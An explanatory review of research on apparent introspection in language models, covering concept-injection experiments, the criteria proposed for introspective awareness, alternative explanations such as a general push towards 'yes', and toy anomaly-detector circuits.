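# Simple mechanisms behind apparent introspection in language models: anomaly detectors and attention tagging

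## Concept injection and what counts as introspection

Introspection is the capacity to observe and reason about one's own mental states. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude, often produce sentences that sound introspective, but those sentences alone are very weak evidence of introspection. Models are trained on text full of people describing what goes on in their heads, so a model can produce a fluent account of its "thoughts" whether or not anything inside it matches. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), working at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tried to get around this problem. He added a known signal to a model's internal activity, left its input text unchanged, and asked whether it detected anything. The model sometimes answered yes and named the signal correctly. In a companion experiment, he told models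 to "think about" a word while writing an unrelated sentence, and measured a stronger trace of that word inside them.

A model's "yes" when asked whether it notices an injected concept is hard to interpret. It could come from something comparable to human introspection, or from a small circuit that responds to any irregularity. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how the model works internally.

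### The parts of a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) uses OLMo 3 32B, an openly released model with 64 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers.

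The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself, with every layer reading from it and adding a result back. Later layers can read whatever a layer adds, unless a layer in between removes it. Experimenters rely on this property when they add a vector of their own.

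Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one token position to another. At the current position a head computes a query from the residual stream, and at that position and every earlier one it computes a key and a value. It compares the query with each key and turns the results into weights that sum to one:

weight of position *j*, as read from position *i* = softmax over *j* of (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

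Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax makes the weights positive and scales them to sum to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values and writes the result into the residual stream at position *i*. Queries and keys therefore determine where a head reads, and values determine what it copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separate, so changing a token's key can make heads read that token more heavily without altering what they would copy from it.

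The other component, the MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It consists of many neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron has a fixed input direction *w*ᵢₙ and a fixed output direction *w*ₒᵤₜ. It measures how far the residual stream *x* points along the first, passes that number through a nonlinear function *g*, and adds the second to the stream in proportion:

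MLP(*x*) = sum over neurons of *g*(*x* · *w*ᵢₙ) *w*ₒᵤₜ

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that neurons' input directions are commonly described as pattern detectors. A neuron activates only when its pattern appears.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, the program samples the next token from them, and the process repeats with the new token attached. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so the logits are also a sum, with one term for each head and each MLP (leaving aside a normalisation step). A researcher can therefore measure how much a particular head contributed to the logit for "Yes".

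A base model has only learned to predict the next token in a large body of text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example dialogues, comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. It also shapes how the model talks about itself, including how readily it denies having thoughts, and these habits affect the results of any experiment that relies on the model's self-reports.

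### Making a concept vector and adding it

To test whether a model can report a state, the experimenter needs to know what the state is. Concept injection supplies one. Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about {word}." and recorded the residual stream at a single layer, on the last token before the reply begins. He repeated this with 100 baseline words, averaged those recordings, and subtracted the average:

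*v*(bread) = *h*("Tell me about bread.") − mean of *h*("Tell me about {other word}.")

The subtraction cancels whatever all the requests share, such as the grammar of the sentence and the fact that an answer is due. What remains roughly represents bread, though the vector may carry other meanings for the model that nobody intended. The recording also comes from a moment when the model is about to talk about bread, so besides representing the word's meaning, the vector probably makes the model somewhat more likely to say it.

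For a few showcase examples, Lindsey built each vector by hand from a pair of contrasting prompts. Subtracting the activations on an ordinary prompt from those on a prompt in capital letters gives an "all caps" vector. When Lindsey injected this vector, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and linked it to loudness or shouting.

Injection itself is one line of arithmetic. At a chosen layer, and at each chosen token position *t*, the experimenter replaces the residual stream *h* with

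*h*ₜ + α*v*

and lets the model run on. The input text stays the same. Every later layer computes from the altered stream, and attention heads carry the effects forward to later tokens. The number α is the injection strength. Papers scale it differently: Lindsey used multiples of the concept vector itself, from 1 to 8, while Rubin and colleagues first shrink the vector to unit length and then multiply by the typical size of the residual stream at that layer, so that their strength of 4 means an addition four times as long as the typical activation. A "4" in one paper and a "4" in another may be very different shocks.

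### The injected-thoughts experiment

In the prompt for Lindsey's main experiment, a speaker says he is an interpretability researcher with access to the model's internals. He explains that he can inject patterns, or "thoughts", into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. He then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" The injection starts just before the line containing the question and continues through the model's whole reply.

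The 50 test words ranged from "dust" and "trumpets" to "secrecy" and "peace". Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, and a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, answered the question affirmatively, identified the right concept, and claimed to detect something before first mentioning the word. The order matters because a model under injection tends to start talking about the concept anyway, and once it has written the word, it can infer from its own text that the concept was injected.

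Claude Opus 4.1 met all these conditions on about 20 percent of trials at the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the model. Injection strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. In 100 control runs without injection, none of the production models claimed to detect anything. Opus 4 did about as well as Opus 4.1. Among the other models, performance was not strongly related to general capability. Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked best, but every category Lindsey tried, including countries and famous people, produced some successes.

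The 20 percent detection rate is ten trials out of 50, at the best of many settings tested, so a fresh run might well give a lower rate. Zero false positives in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. Even with these caveats, a model that answers yes on a fifth of the injected trials and never on the clean ones is responding to the injection somehow. Its denials carry almost no information. If half of all trials have injections and the model detects 20 percent of them, there is still a 44 percent chance of an injection when it answers no.

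The grading is also lenient. The judge's instructions allow a reply that claims detection "along with" the word, and they list "I find myself being drawn to the idea of {word}" as an acceptable answer. A model could produce that sentence even if the injection did little more than make it likelier to say the word. A clear "yes, I detect an injected thought" before any hint of the concept is much stronger evidence of introspection.

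The model usually failed, and how it failed depended on the injection's strength. At low strengths it mostly denied detecting anything. Sometimes it did so even though the concept was clearly affecting its response, as when Opus 4.1, injected with "ocean", reported no injected thought and then remarked on how calm the ocean was. At high strengths the concept dominated the response. With "vegetables" injected, the model said that fruits and vegetables were good for it, and with "dust" it described a faint speck, as if it could see one. Even stronger injections produced garbled text. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, describes a "sweet spot" between too weak and too strong.

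In another failure, the model at first denied any injected thought after Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a later layer. It then used the word in the middle of a sentence about its normal mental state, stopped, called this odd, and reversed its answer. It detected the injection only by reading its own output. The production models gave no false positives, but some of the unreleased "helpful-only" variants, which Anthropic had post-trained to avoid refusals, claimed to detect thoughts that nobody had injected. The base models Lindsey tested generally did so fairly often, and none had a success rate higher than its false positive rate.

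### Four criteria

The amphitheaters reply gave the right final answer, but it doesn't count as introspective awareness because it fails the third of Lindsey's four conditions.

The first condition, accuracy, requires the model's description of its internal state to be true. Models often fail this condition, for instance by claiming knowledge they lack. The second condition, grounding, requires the description to depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. When a model calls itself "a transformer-based language model", the description is accurate but not grounded, because the model learned the phrase in training and would repeat it without inspecting its own architecture. Injection tests grounding directly, since the experimenter changes the state and checks whether the report changes with it.

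The third condition, internality, requires the causal path from state to report to stay inside the model. A model fails this condition if it infers that someone has jailbroken it (tricked it into ignoring its rules) by rereading its strange replies, since any outside reader could have drawn the same inference. As a contrast, Anthropic cites "Golden Gate Claude", a model it released in 2024 with a permanently amplified representation of the Golden Gate Bridge. That model talked about the bridge constantly and showed no sign of noticing this until its repeated mentions had accumulated in the text.

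The fourth condition, which Lindsey calls metacognitive representation, is the difficult one. The report must derive from an internal representation of the state itself, rather than merely translate the state into words. His example is a model asked what it is thinking about while someone stimulates the neurons that drive it to say "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", as anyone would given the question, and the stimulation supplies the last word. The finished sentence is accurate and grounded, and the influence stayed inside the model. But before the last word, nothing in the model registered that it was having a thought about love. The model lacked a second-order representation, which is a representation of another of its own representations.

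Lindsey says he did not demonstrate this fourth property directly. His indirect evidence rests on how he phrased the question, which was whether the model detects an unexpected thought. Injecting the concept "love" may push the model to say "love", but that push doesn't help it answer "yes". Some process must first turn the presence of the unusual state into information the model can use to answer. Lindsey concludes that the model must in some way have represented the recognition internally, though perhaps only the recognition that something in the context was unusual.

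The argument establishes an extra step between the injected vector and the answer, but it is less clear that this step has to be a representation *of a thought*. It could instead be an internal quantity that rises whenever activations look abnormal and pushes the model towards "yes". Whether such a quantity counts as metacognitive is disputed. The criteria have still become popular. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), which traces such reports to individual attention heads, adopts all four.

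### Why noticing is harder to explain than naming

Lindsey thinks naming the right word is the easy part, though it can seem the most impressive, and the arithmetic of the residual stream supports this. Suppose the experimenter adds α*v*(bread) near the end of the model. The logit of any token is, up to normalisation, the product of the residual stream with a fixed vector *u* for that token. The injection therefore raises the logit of "bread" by about α*v*(bread) · *u*(bread). That product is likely to be large, since the recording used to make *v*(bread) comes from a model about to discuss bread. Once a reply has reached "the thought is about", the higher logit is more or less enough to produce the word.

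There is no such shortcut to "yes". Dust and trumpets have nothing to do with an affirmative answer, yet many different vectors must all produce one, while the unmodified model keeps answering "no". The mere presence of a concept can't be the trigger either, because a strong representation of bread is normal in the middle of a recipe but out of place in a conversation about neural networks. The model must, in effect, compute whether its current activations fit the rest of the context.

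With other kinds of vector, the model sometimes reported an injection without seeming to identify what was injected. Lindsey also injected random directions, which stand for no concept. These had no effect until they were much larger, matching the size of a concept vector at strength 8, and even then the model reported an injection on only 9 of 100 trials. It reported concept vectors with the sign reversed about as often as ordinary ones at strength 4. In both cases, the words it claimed to find, such as "mirror", "Pennsylvania" and "home", showed no discernible pattern, and Lindsey suspects that it made them up. The detection could still be genuine, since a model can register that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

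In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure detection and identification separately in openly available models. Their detection rate is the share of injected runs in which the model reports an injection, and their false positive rate is the same share in runs without injection. They credit a model with introspective awareness only where the detection rate exceeds the false positive rate. To measure identification, they bypass the yes-or-no question with a prefill, which is an opening that the experimenter writes for the model's reply. The prefill is "Yes, I detect an injected thought", and they check whether the model completes the sentence with the right word. Lindsey's 20 percent combines the two abilities, because a trial succeeded only if the model both detected the injection and named the concept.

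Researchers intervene on the model's components to find out what produces the "yes", because behaviour alone can't show this. They mainly use two techniques. One is ablation, which removes a component's contribution, for example by setting an attention head's output to zero during an injected run. If detection drops sharply while the model otherwise behaves normally, detection depended on that head. Researchers can also ablate a single direction in the residual stream by measuring the stream's component along that direction and subtracting it, so that later layers get no information from it.

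In activation patching, the researcher runs the model once with an injection and once without, copies one component's output from the injected run into the clean one, and checks whether the model now reports a thought that nobody injected. If it does, that output was enough to trigger the report. Patching and ablation can give different results. A head may be sufficient without being necessary, because a second head does the same job when the first is removed, so a component may still be involved even if the model keeps reporting the thought after that component is ablated.

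Lindsey did not run such a search for components. He speculated about possible mechanisms, deliberately favoring the simplest that would fit, and considered several narrow circuits a more prosaic explanation than one general faculty of self-inspection. He also pointed out that the models had never encountered concept injection during training, so any explanation has to involve something that developed for another purpose. This leaves open how simple a mechanism could produce these reports.

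## Explanations that need no detector

A model could say "yes" more often under injection even if nothing inside it registers that its activations are abnormal. The vector might make "yes" a likelier answer to any question. It might make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought about bread is the easiest way to do that. Or the model might write something odd and infer from its own text that something is abnormal. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) uses the term "causal bypassing" for the general worry that an intervention can produce a true report by a route that doesn't pass through the state the report is about.

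### A push towards "yes"

If injection makes the model more likely to say "yes" in general, it should also do so on questions unrelated to injected thoughts. Lindsey put 20 such questions to Claude Opus 4.1, and the correct answer to each was "no". Half were about the world ("Do penguins live at the North Pole?") and half about the model ("Do you get tired?"). Injection did not raise the share of "yes" answers, and the replies stayed coherent at strength 2, which was enough for detection.

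In *Introspection or confusion?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Victor Godet (2025) came to the opposite conclusion about a much smaller model, Mistral-22B. He asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, told it to answer only yes or no, and added the "all caps" vector to the residual stream at the last token. The model always answered no without the vector, but answered yes when the injection was strong enough. Under a strong enough injection, it also sometimes said yes when he asked whether it believed that 1+1=3.

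Godet did not rely on counting answers. He measured the gap between two logits:

Δ = logit("Yes") − logit("No")

A negative Δ favours "No". As Godet increased the injection strength, Δ rose along similar curves for both questions, and it responded to injection at the same layers. Smaller Qwen and Llama models behaved the same way, including some with only half a billion to a billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B showed a similarly uniform shift. Godet attributes this to confusion, arguing that Δ is around zero on average, so a question the model firmly answers "No" starts far below average and almost any disturbance will bring Δ closer to zero.

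His result and Lindsey's can both be right, because a sampled answer depends on Δ through a curve that is very flat at its ends. If the model chooses only between the two words,

P("Yes") = 1 / (1 + *e*^−Δ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Δ is −5 for the question about injected thoughts and −10 for the one about penguins at the North Pole, and that injection adds 5 to both. The probability of "Yes" rises from 0.7 percent to 50 percent on the first question, and from 0.005 percent to 0.7 percent on the second. Someone who sampled 50 answers to each would see the model detect about half the injections and, most likely, never answer "Yes" about the penguins, even though injection shifted Δ equally for both questions. Godet found this pattern in Mistral at an injection strength of about 6, where the model said yes to the question about the injected thought and no to the one about the sum.

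This is a fair objection to Lindsey's control, which reports the share of affirmative answers but not the logits. It is much weaker as evidence about Claude. Godet's prompt never explains what an injected thought is, his plots compare the detection question with a single sum, and he says his experiments have no bearing on larger models. A commenter on Godet's post reran the test on Gemma 2, with concept vectors built by Lindsey's method, and got mixed results. The answers to the two questions shifted together with "water" but not with "sandwich". They separated cleanly more often in the 27-billion-parameter version than in the 9-billion one.

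The LessWrong post *Introspection or entropy* extends the comparison to 14 open models. Its author measured how far injection moves Δ on the detection question and subtracted how far it moves Δ on factual questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" A model that detects injections should have a clearly positive score. The average was +0.013, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.138 to +0.163, but scores varied widely between models. Qwen-1.7B scored +4.14 and Llama-3B +3.27, while OLMo-7B and Qwen-32B both scored near −2.8. It would be strange if the 1.7B Qwen model had a detector and the 32B one lacked it, so these scores probably also reflect how each model handles the specific questions.

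The same author then reversed the questions, asking "Is the Earth round?" and "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" If injection biases the model towards "yes", it should strengthen the correct "yes" to the first question, but if it only makes the model less sure, it should weaken that answer. The averages for individual models were again mixed, but sorting the questions by their starting Δ made the pattern much clearer. Injection moved large gaps towards zero, whether they were positive or negative. The generic effect is therefore better described as a push towards indecision than towards "yes". A researcher replying to the post objected that the injection stays on while the model answers, so the vector is still distorting the output directly.

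Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, asked two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, Lindsey's 20 questions. They injected the ten concepts that each model detected most often, at 15 layers and five strengths, for a total of 15,000 injected trials per model. Among the questions that each model had answered "no" without injection, the rate of "yes" answers rose much for only one. Qwen said it had a special interest in fruits on 22.7 percent of trials, and Llama said that snakes have eyelids on 11.2 percent. Qwen had wrongly answered "yes" to two other questions without injection. With injection, it answered "yes" to them 51.5 and 54.0 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected if injection pushed it towards indecision. This before-and-after comparison is rough because the baseline was a single answer per question.

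They also looked at the logits, which addresses Godet's objection more directly. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step for computing token scores to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist. On the control questions, injection left the ratio of P("yes") to P("no") at or below its normal level at most layers. On the detection question, it raised the ratio in the middle layers, often by a factor of 10 to 1,000, even on trials where the model went on to answer "no". The paper's appendix gives far larger factors for what seems to be the same comparison, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is the opposite of what uniform confusion predicts.

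Questions about penguins and snakes are easy controls, however, because they share neither the topic nor the form of the detection question, which tells the model that something strange will happen on half of all trials. When Lederman and Mahowald kept that framing, false answers became common. At layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen claimed on 29 percent of trials that it had hands it could feel. Asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it said yes on 16.3 percent of coherent trials. Lederman and Mahowald also showed the injected model a transcript of another model and asked whether that model had received an injection. The transcript contained no clue, but at many layers the injected model said yes about as often as it did when asked about itself.

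At those layers, a "yes" about itself is weak evidence that the model detected an injection. The result doesn't prove that the "yes" is only a bias, though, because a model that registers something unusual in its own activations might also let this affect its answer about another model. Lederman and Mahowald concentrated their later tests on layers and strengths where the model rarely said yes about the other model. This choice guarantees a gap between detection and that one control. It doesn't guarantee a gap for the questions about hands and cows, but the model also said yes to those less often than it detected real injections. At layer 30, averaged over strengths, Qwen detected 53.9 percent of injections. So in the largest open models, injection biases answers towards "yes" when the question resembles the detection question, and detection exceeds that bias only at some layers.

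### Detection as a pretext

A model steered with a bread vector is more likely to say "bread", but it can do so naturally in reply to the detection question only if it answers "yes". Language models can prepare for words that come later in a reply, so this tendency could make "yes" more likely as the first word. If so, the model should report detecting the vector much less often when it can mention the concept without answering "yes".

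Lindsey changed the last line of the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Claude Opus 4.1 could then say "no" and still talk about an injected concept such as bread, so it no longer needed to claim a detection as a pretext for mentioning it. It still detected the injection in 9 of 50 trials (18 percent), compared with about 20 percent with the original wording. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 31 percent, so the test rules out the pretext as the main explanation but would miss a modest contribution from it.

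In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues ran the same variant on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B and added a harsher one, in which the prompt promises a reward for detection but a penalty for mentioning any concept. A model that claimed detection as a pretext for mentioning the concept would therefore incur the penalty. Both models still detected injections at moderate rates, with no false positives, under both prompts and under another that falsely put the injection rate at 20 percent and asked them to be conservative.

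When one variant of the prompt demanded a rigid "Detection: Yes/No" format, Gemma's detection rate dropped, though Qwen's did not. The pretext explanation could account for this drop, because the format left Gemma no room to elaborate. It is just as possible that the format made Gemma fall back on its default answer, and the penalty variant, which tests the pretext much more directly, suggests that it did. Two other prompts lowered detection and raised false positives in both models. One asked whether the model noticed anything unusual without explaining injection, and the other described injections as strong associations "on the tip of your tongue".

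What models say after "yes" also counts against the pretext explanation. If a model claimed detection in order to say the injected word, it should then say that word. But Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen named the right concept on at most 13.9 percent of trials at any layer, while it claimed detection far more often. Claude's reports of reversed vectors are also hard to explain this way, since a reversed bread vector should make the model less likely to mention bread.

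### Reading its own output

Models sometimes infer an injection from their own words, as in Claude's "amphitheaters" reply. If this were the usual route, the claim of detection would come after the odd word. Lindsey's grading excludes such replies, but a reply can show signs of the injection before it names anything. Macar and colleagues quote a reply from Gemma 3 27B under a "chocolate" injection that begins "Oh... oh wow. Okay. Yes. I detect something." The model could have inferred the injection from its own exclamation.

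In many cases, Qwen's decision is clear before it has written anything it could read back. Lederman and Mahowald had a grader judge nearly 3,000 of its replies one word at a time, and in a substantial portion of them the first token already made the decision clear. They also ran trials in which the injection stopped at the end of the prompt, so that nothing interfered directly with the reply. Detection hardly changed. The difference was not significant at four layers and was small at the others, while mentions of the injected concept fell steeply at later layers. The reply was not entirely free of the injection's influence, because traces of it survive in the keys and values computed on the prompt. Still, if the model detected injections by noticing that it was saying strange things, we would expect fewer detections when it says fewer strange things.

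In another of their experiments they planted the strange text themselves. The standard prompt contains a short turn in which the model says "Ok." before the trial begins. They replaced this with the concept word, so that the model appeared to have said "Bread." for no reason. With no injection, neither Qwen nor Llama ever took this as a sign of an injected thought. With an injection, the planted word raised detection by up to 11.4 percentage points in Qwen and 7.8 in Llama. Odd text in the model's own turn is therefore not enough to produce a "yes", although it helps a model that is already under injection. (The idea that an altered model finds the *prompt* improbable, and infers an injection from that, needs separate tests.)

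### Concepts that happen to point towards "yes"

A general push towards indecision could bring the probability of "yes" to about a half, but it should affect most concepts alike. Gemma 3 27B doesn't fit this pattern. When Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts on 100 trials each, the model detected 55 of them at least 90 percent of the time and 63 of them never. It reported "garlic" on every trial and "pillows" on none.

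A more refined bias could produce this spread. Suppose there is a fixed direction *d* in activation space that promotes "yes". Concept vectors point along it to different degrees by accident, and

Δ = *b* + α(*v* · *d*)

where *b* is the model's strongly negative starting point and α the injection strength. If garlic has a large product with *d*, it will carry Δ well above zero, and pillows never will. At no point does the model compare its state with the context. If *d* promotes "yes" to any question, the best-detected concepts should be exactly the ones that cause false answers elsewhere. Lederman and Mahowald used their ten best-detected concepts on the unrelated questions, and these concepts mostly failed to do so.

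Macar and colleagues tested the idea by modifying the concept vectors. They counted a concept as a success if Gemma detected it on at least 32 percent of trials, which gave 242 successes and 258 failures. Subtracting the average failure vector from the average success vector gives a natural candidate for the direction *d*. Each concept vector splits into a projection, the part along this direction, and a residual, the rest. They swapped one part at a time with the same part from a random concept in the other group. If detection depended only on this direction, swapping projections would turn successes into failures and vice versa, and swapping residuals would change nothing.

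| Concepts | Detection, own vector | Projection swapped | Residual swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Failure | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

The two groups start 57 points apart. Swapping the projection moves a group a little under half that distance, and swapping the residual moves it about two fifths. Both parts evidently matter to a similar degree.

This is less conclusive than it looks. If the true *d* differs from the direction they chose, some of it lies in the residual, and both swaps would have an effect even if only one direction matters. The researchers repeated the swaps with the direction that best predicted detection rates in a ridge regression, a linear fit with a safeguard against overfitting. The projection now mattered less. Swapping it lowered successes from 65.3 to 49.6 percent, while swapping the residual lowered them to 31.6 percent. But 500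 concepts are too few to determine a direction in 5,376 dimensions, so this test doesn't rule out a single direction that nobody has located precisely, either.

Their other experiment doesn't depend on finding the direction. Take two concepts, A and B, and inject A − B on some trials and B − A on others. These vectors are exact opposites. Whatever *d* is, their products with it are equal in size and opposite in sign, so they move Δ in opposite directions from its starting point:

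"no" ← B − A · · · no injection · · · | threshold | · · · A − B → "yes"

The model gives no false positives, so without an injection it is on the "no" side of the threshold. If injecting A − B moves it across to "yes", injecting B − A moves it equally far in the opposite direction, farther into the "no" side. A different *d* could reverse which injection produces "yes", but no *d* can make both do so. Both injections can produce "yes" only if something in the model responds to a change regardless of its sign.

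Both injections triggered detection in 23.3 percent of 1,000 random pairs of success concepts and in 3.2 percent of 1,000 pairs of failure concepts. A single linear direction cannot explain either result. A linear bias may still contribute to many individual detections, because most success pairs did not trigger detection both ways.

General confusion, unlike a fixed direction, would also produce detections whether a vector is added or subtracted, since it doesn't depend on the vector's sign. But it doesn't obviously explain why success pairs produce detections in both directions seven times as often as failure pairs. It also predicts that answers to unrelated questions will shift along with answers to the detection question, and in the largest models they mostly didn't. The evidence against confusion and the evidence against a fixed direction come from different models, though, and findings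 from Qwen3-235B may not hold for Gemma.

Macar and colleagues also looked for components that would carry such a bias. They used transcoder features, which are units in a separately trained, sparser approximation of the model's MLP layers and are easier to interpret than single neurons. They selected the 200 features that pushed the answer most strongly towards "Yes", several of which respond to interjections and other emphatic phrases in informal text. Ablating these 200 features during injected runs made no meaningful difference to detection, and copying their activity from injected runs into clean runs produced almost no detection. The features therefore don't appear to cause the "Yes", although injection activates them.

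The direction that separates successes from failures still affects the model's replies, which suggests how a partial bias could arise. Under the logit lens, one end of the direction favours tokens such as "facts" and "knowledge", and the other favours tokens such as "confused" and "ambiguous". When the researchers added this direction to Gemma's residual stream on ordinary prompts, the replies became more enthusiastic and assertive and less cautious. An injection with this side effect could well make "Yes, I detect something" more likely than a careful denial.

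A concept's position along that direction accounts for about 31 percent of the variance in detection rates between concepts. The best linear prediction from the whole concept vector accounts for 44 percent. A prediction from 4,500 transcoder features in later layers accounts for 62 percent, although part of that gain may come from those features being closer to the answer. Together with the swaps, these figures suggest that a linear bias could explain roughly 30 to 50 percent of the differences between concepts in Gemma 3 27B. Such a bias would help explain why the model reports garlic more often than pillows, but it would explain little about why the model reports injections at all. There is also little reason to apply the estimate to Claude, since Claude Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns, while the concepts that Gemma never detected include irony, karma and skepticism.

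## How single units could flag an abnormal state

Lindsey suggests that a model may contain an anomaly detector, a mechanism that becomes active when activations differ from what the context would predict. He notes that a single MLP layer could, in principle, detect departures from a fixed normal state by using one neuron for each monitored direction. He adds that the real mechanism must be more sophisticated. The simple version is still useful because it is about as simple as a detector can be and it predicts which injections a model should notice.

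### A worked example

A neuron of this kind would compute

activity = ReLU(*w* · (*h* − *μ*) − *θ*)

Here *h* is the residual stream at the current token and *μ* is its normal value at that point, so *h* − *μ* is the departure from normal. The vector *w* has length one and gives the direction the neuron responds to, and the dot product measures how far the departure extends along it. Activations always vary a little, so this distance must exceed a threshold *θ*. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the neuron outputs zero up to the threshold and then responds in proportion to the excess.

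Expanding *w* · (*h* − *μ*) − *θ* gives *w* · *h* − (*w* · *μ* + *θ*). The term in parentheses is constant, so the neuron needs only an input direction and a fixed offset.

It also responds to one sign only. To catch a departure in either direction along *w*, the layer needs a second neuron with input direction −*w*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both neurons have a threshold of 1, and that each subtracts 3 times its activity from a later unit that promotes the answer "No" and starts at 10. Writing *p* for the projection *w* · (*h* − *μ*),

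"No" unit = ReLU(10 − 3 ReLU(*p* − 1) − 3 ReLU(−*p* − 1))

Let "Yes" have a fixed score of 4, and let the model give whichever answer scores higher.

| Projection *p* | Active neuron's output | "No" unit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10 | No |
| 2 or −2 | 1 | 7 | No |
| 4 or −4 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 5 or −5 | 4 | 0 | Yes |

The answer flips once the projection is beyond 3 in either direction. The "No" unit's activity, plotted against *p*, forms an upside-down V with a blunt tip. Macar and colleagues later found this shape in units that promote "No" in Gemma 3 27B. A single neuron that responds directly to *p* can't produce it, because its activity can only rise or only fall as *p* grows. The shape therefore suggests that a unit showing it receives input from other units.

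In the example, the model says "yes" because the signal that usually makes it say "no" is no longer active. Nothing directly promotes "Yes", which would explain why ablating the features that promote "Yes" made no difference in Gemma.

The threshold is harder to test. Macar and colleagues built artificial vectors along the line from the average missed concept to the average detected one, and slightly beyond it. Detection rose along an S-shaped curve and passed 50 percent at 1.15 times the distance between the two averages. The toy detector would produce a similar curve if the model sampled its answers, but so would a plain bias towards "yes", because softmax turns a steadily rising score into an S-shaped curve. The injections of opposite vectors separate the two explanations much better, because a pair of neurons responds to both signs.

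### What counts as normal

Training fixes the neuron's offset, so the neuron compares every prompt with the same *μ*, even though the normal state depends on the prompt. Suppose that *w* is the bread direction and that *μ* suits a conversation about neural networks. In the middle of a recipe, *p* might be 5 without any interference. The "No" unit would be inactive, and the model would report an injected thought if asked. If an experimenter then removed the bread component from the model's activations, *p* would fall to 0 and the model would report that everything was normal.

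To avoid this, other components would have to supply the baseline. For example, an attention head could estimate from earlier tokens how much the text is about bread and write the result into the residual stream along a separate direction *u*. A neuron with input direction *w* − *u* would then respond only when bread is represented more strongly than the context accounts for. This is a small addition for one direction, but the model would need a similar mechanism for every direction it monitors.

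It isn't clear that models have solved this problem. Lindsey's main experiment uses the same prompt on every trial, so a neuron with a fixed *μ* would work well enough. Most of the alternative prompts that Macar and colleagues tried are also about injected thoughts, and none puts the model in a setting where the injected concept would be normal. A better test would inject the concept of bread into a model that is already discussing bread, and measure whether the model detects the injection less often.

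There is one hint that Gemma's baseline is fragile. Macar and colleagues numbered their trials from 1 to 10 and got no false positives, but some higher numbers did produce them. With "Trial 30" in the prompt, the model reliably reported a thought about apples. A detector with a badly fitting baseline might misfire like this when the prompt changes slightly, but an odd word association unrelated to monitoring could also explain the report.

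### More directions than neurons

An MLP layer in Gemma 3 27B would have about 21,500 neurons, assuming the usual four for each of the residual stream's 5,376 dimensions. Suppose a neuron detects an injected vector only if the vector is within 60 degrees of *w*, so that at least half its length lies along *w*. The layer would then need more than 10³⁰⁰ neurons to detect every possible vector, because in so many dimensions almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to any given neuron's *w*.

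The layer could instead add up many weak responses, but ordinary variation along thousands of axes would add up too. If the thresholds were zero, a pair of neurons on each of 5,376 perpendicular axes would respond to any injection, and the layer has enough neurons for that. This detector would be most sensitive to the wrong vectors, though. A random vector spreads its length over all the axes, and the sizes of its projections add up to about 58 times the total for a vector of the same length along one axis. If concept vectors lie along a few of the axes, the model should notice random vectors far more easily than concepts, but Lindsey found the reverse.

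Real concept vectors are spread unevenly through the space, though. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two concept vectors averages close to zero but has a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with about 0.014 for random directions in 5,376 dimensions. Vectors scattered evenly in only a dozen or so dimensions would show about the same spread as Gemma's. A fairly small number of well-placed neurons could therefore cover most concepts without covering the whole space. Lindsey similarly suspects that the mechanism covers only certain directions or a certain subspace, since Claude missed some concepts at strengths that were sufficient for others.

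### Random, reversed and ordinary vectors

A detector with patchy coverage should mostly miss random directions, and Claude Opus 4.1 did, even when the random vectors were as long as a concept vector at strength 8. But the toy detector predicts a much wider gap between random vectors and concept vectors. Among 21,500 neurons with randomly chosen directions, the best-aligned one would pick up only 5 or 6 percent of a random vector's length. The random vector would therefore have to be nearly 20 times as long as a perfectly aligned one to reach the same threshold, but Lindsey's random vectors needed to be only two to four times as long as the most effective concept vectors. Perhaps concept vectors align only loosely with the neurons that respond to them, or a disturbance of that size may produce an occasional "yes" through another mechanism.

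Either way, the result counts against a simpler detector that responds to any large change, whatever its direction. A control in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* also counts against it. Three smaller models had to identify which of ten tokens had been altered, and with random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors, their accuracy fell below the 10 percent expected from guessing. This comparison somewhat favours concept vectors, because the researchers had kept only the 300 concepts that the models located best. But length also doesn't explain why Gemma detected some concepts more often than others. Longer concept vectors were, if anything, slightly less likely to be detected (correlation −0.15).

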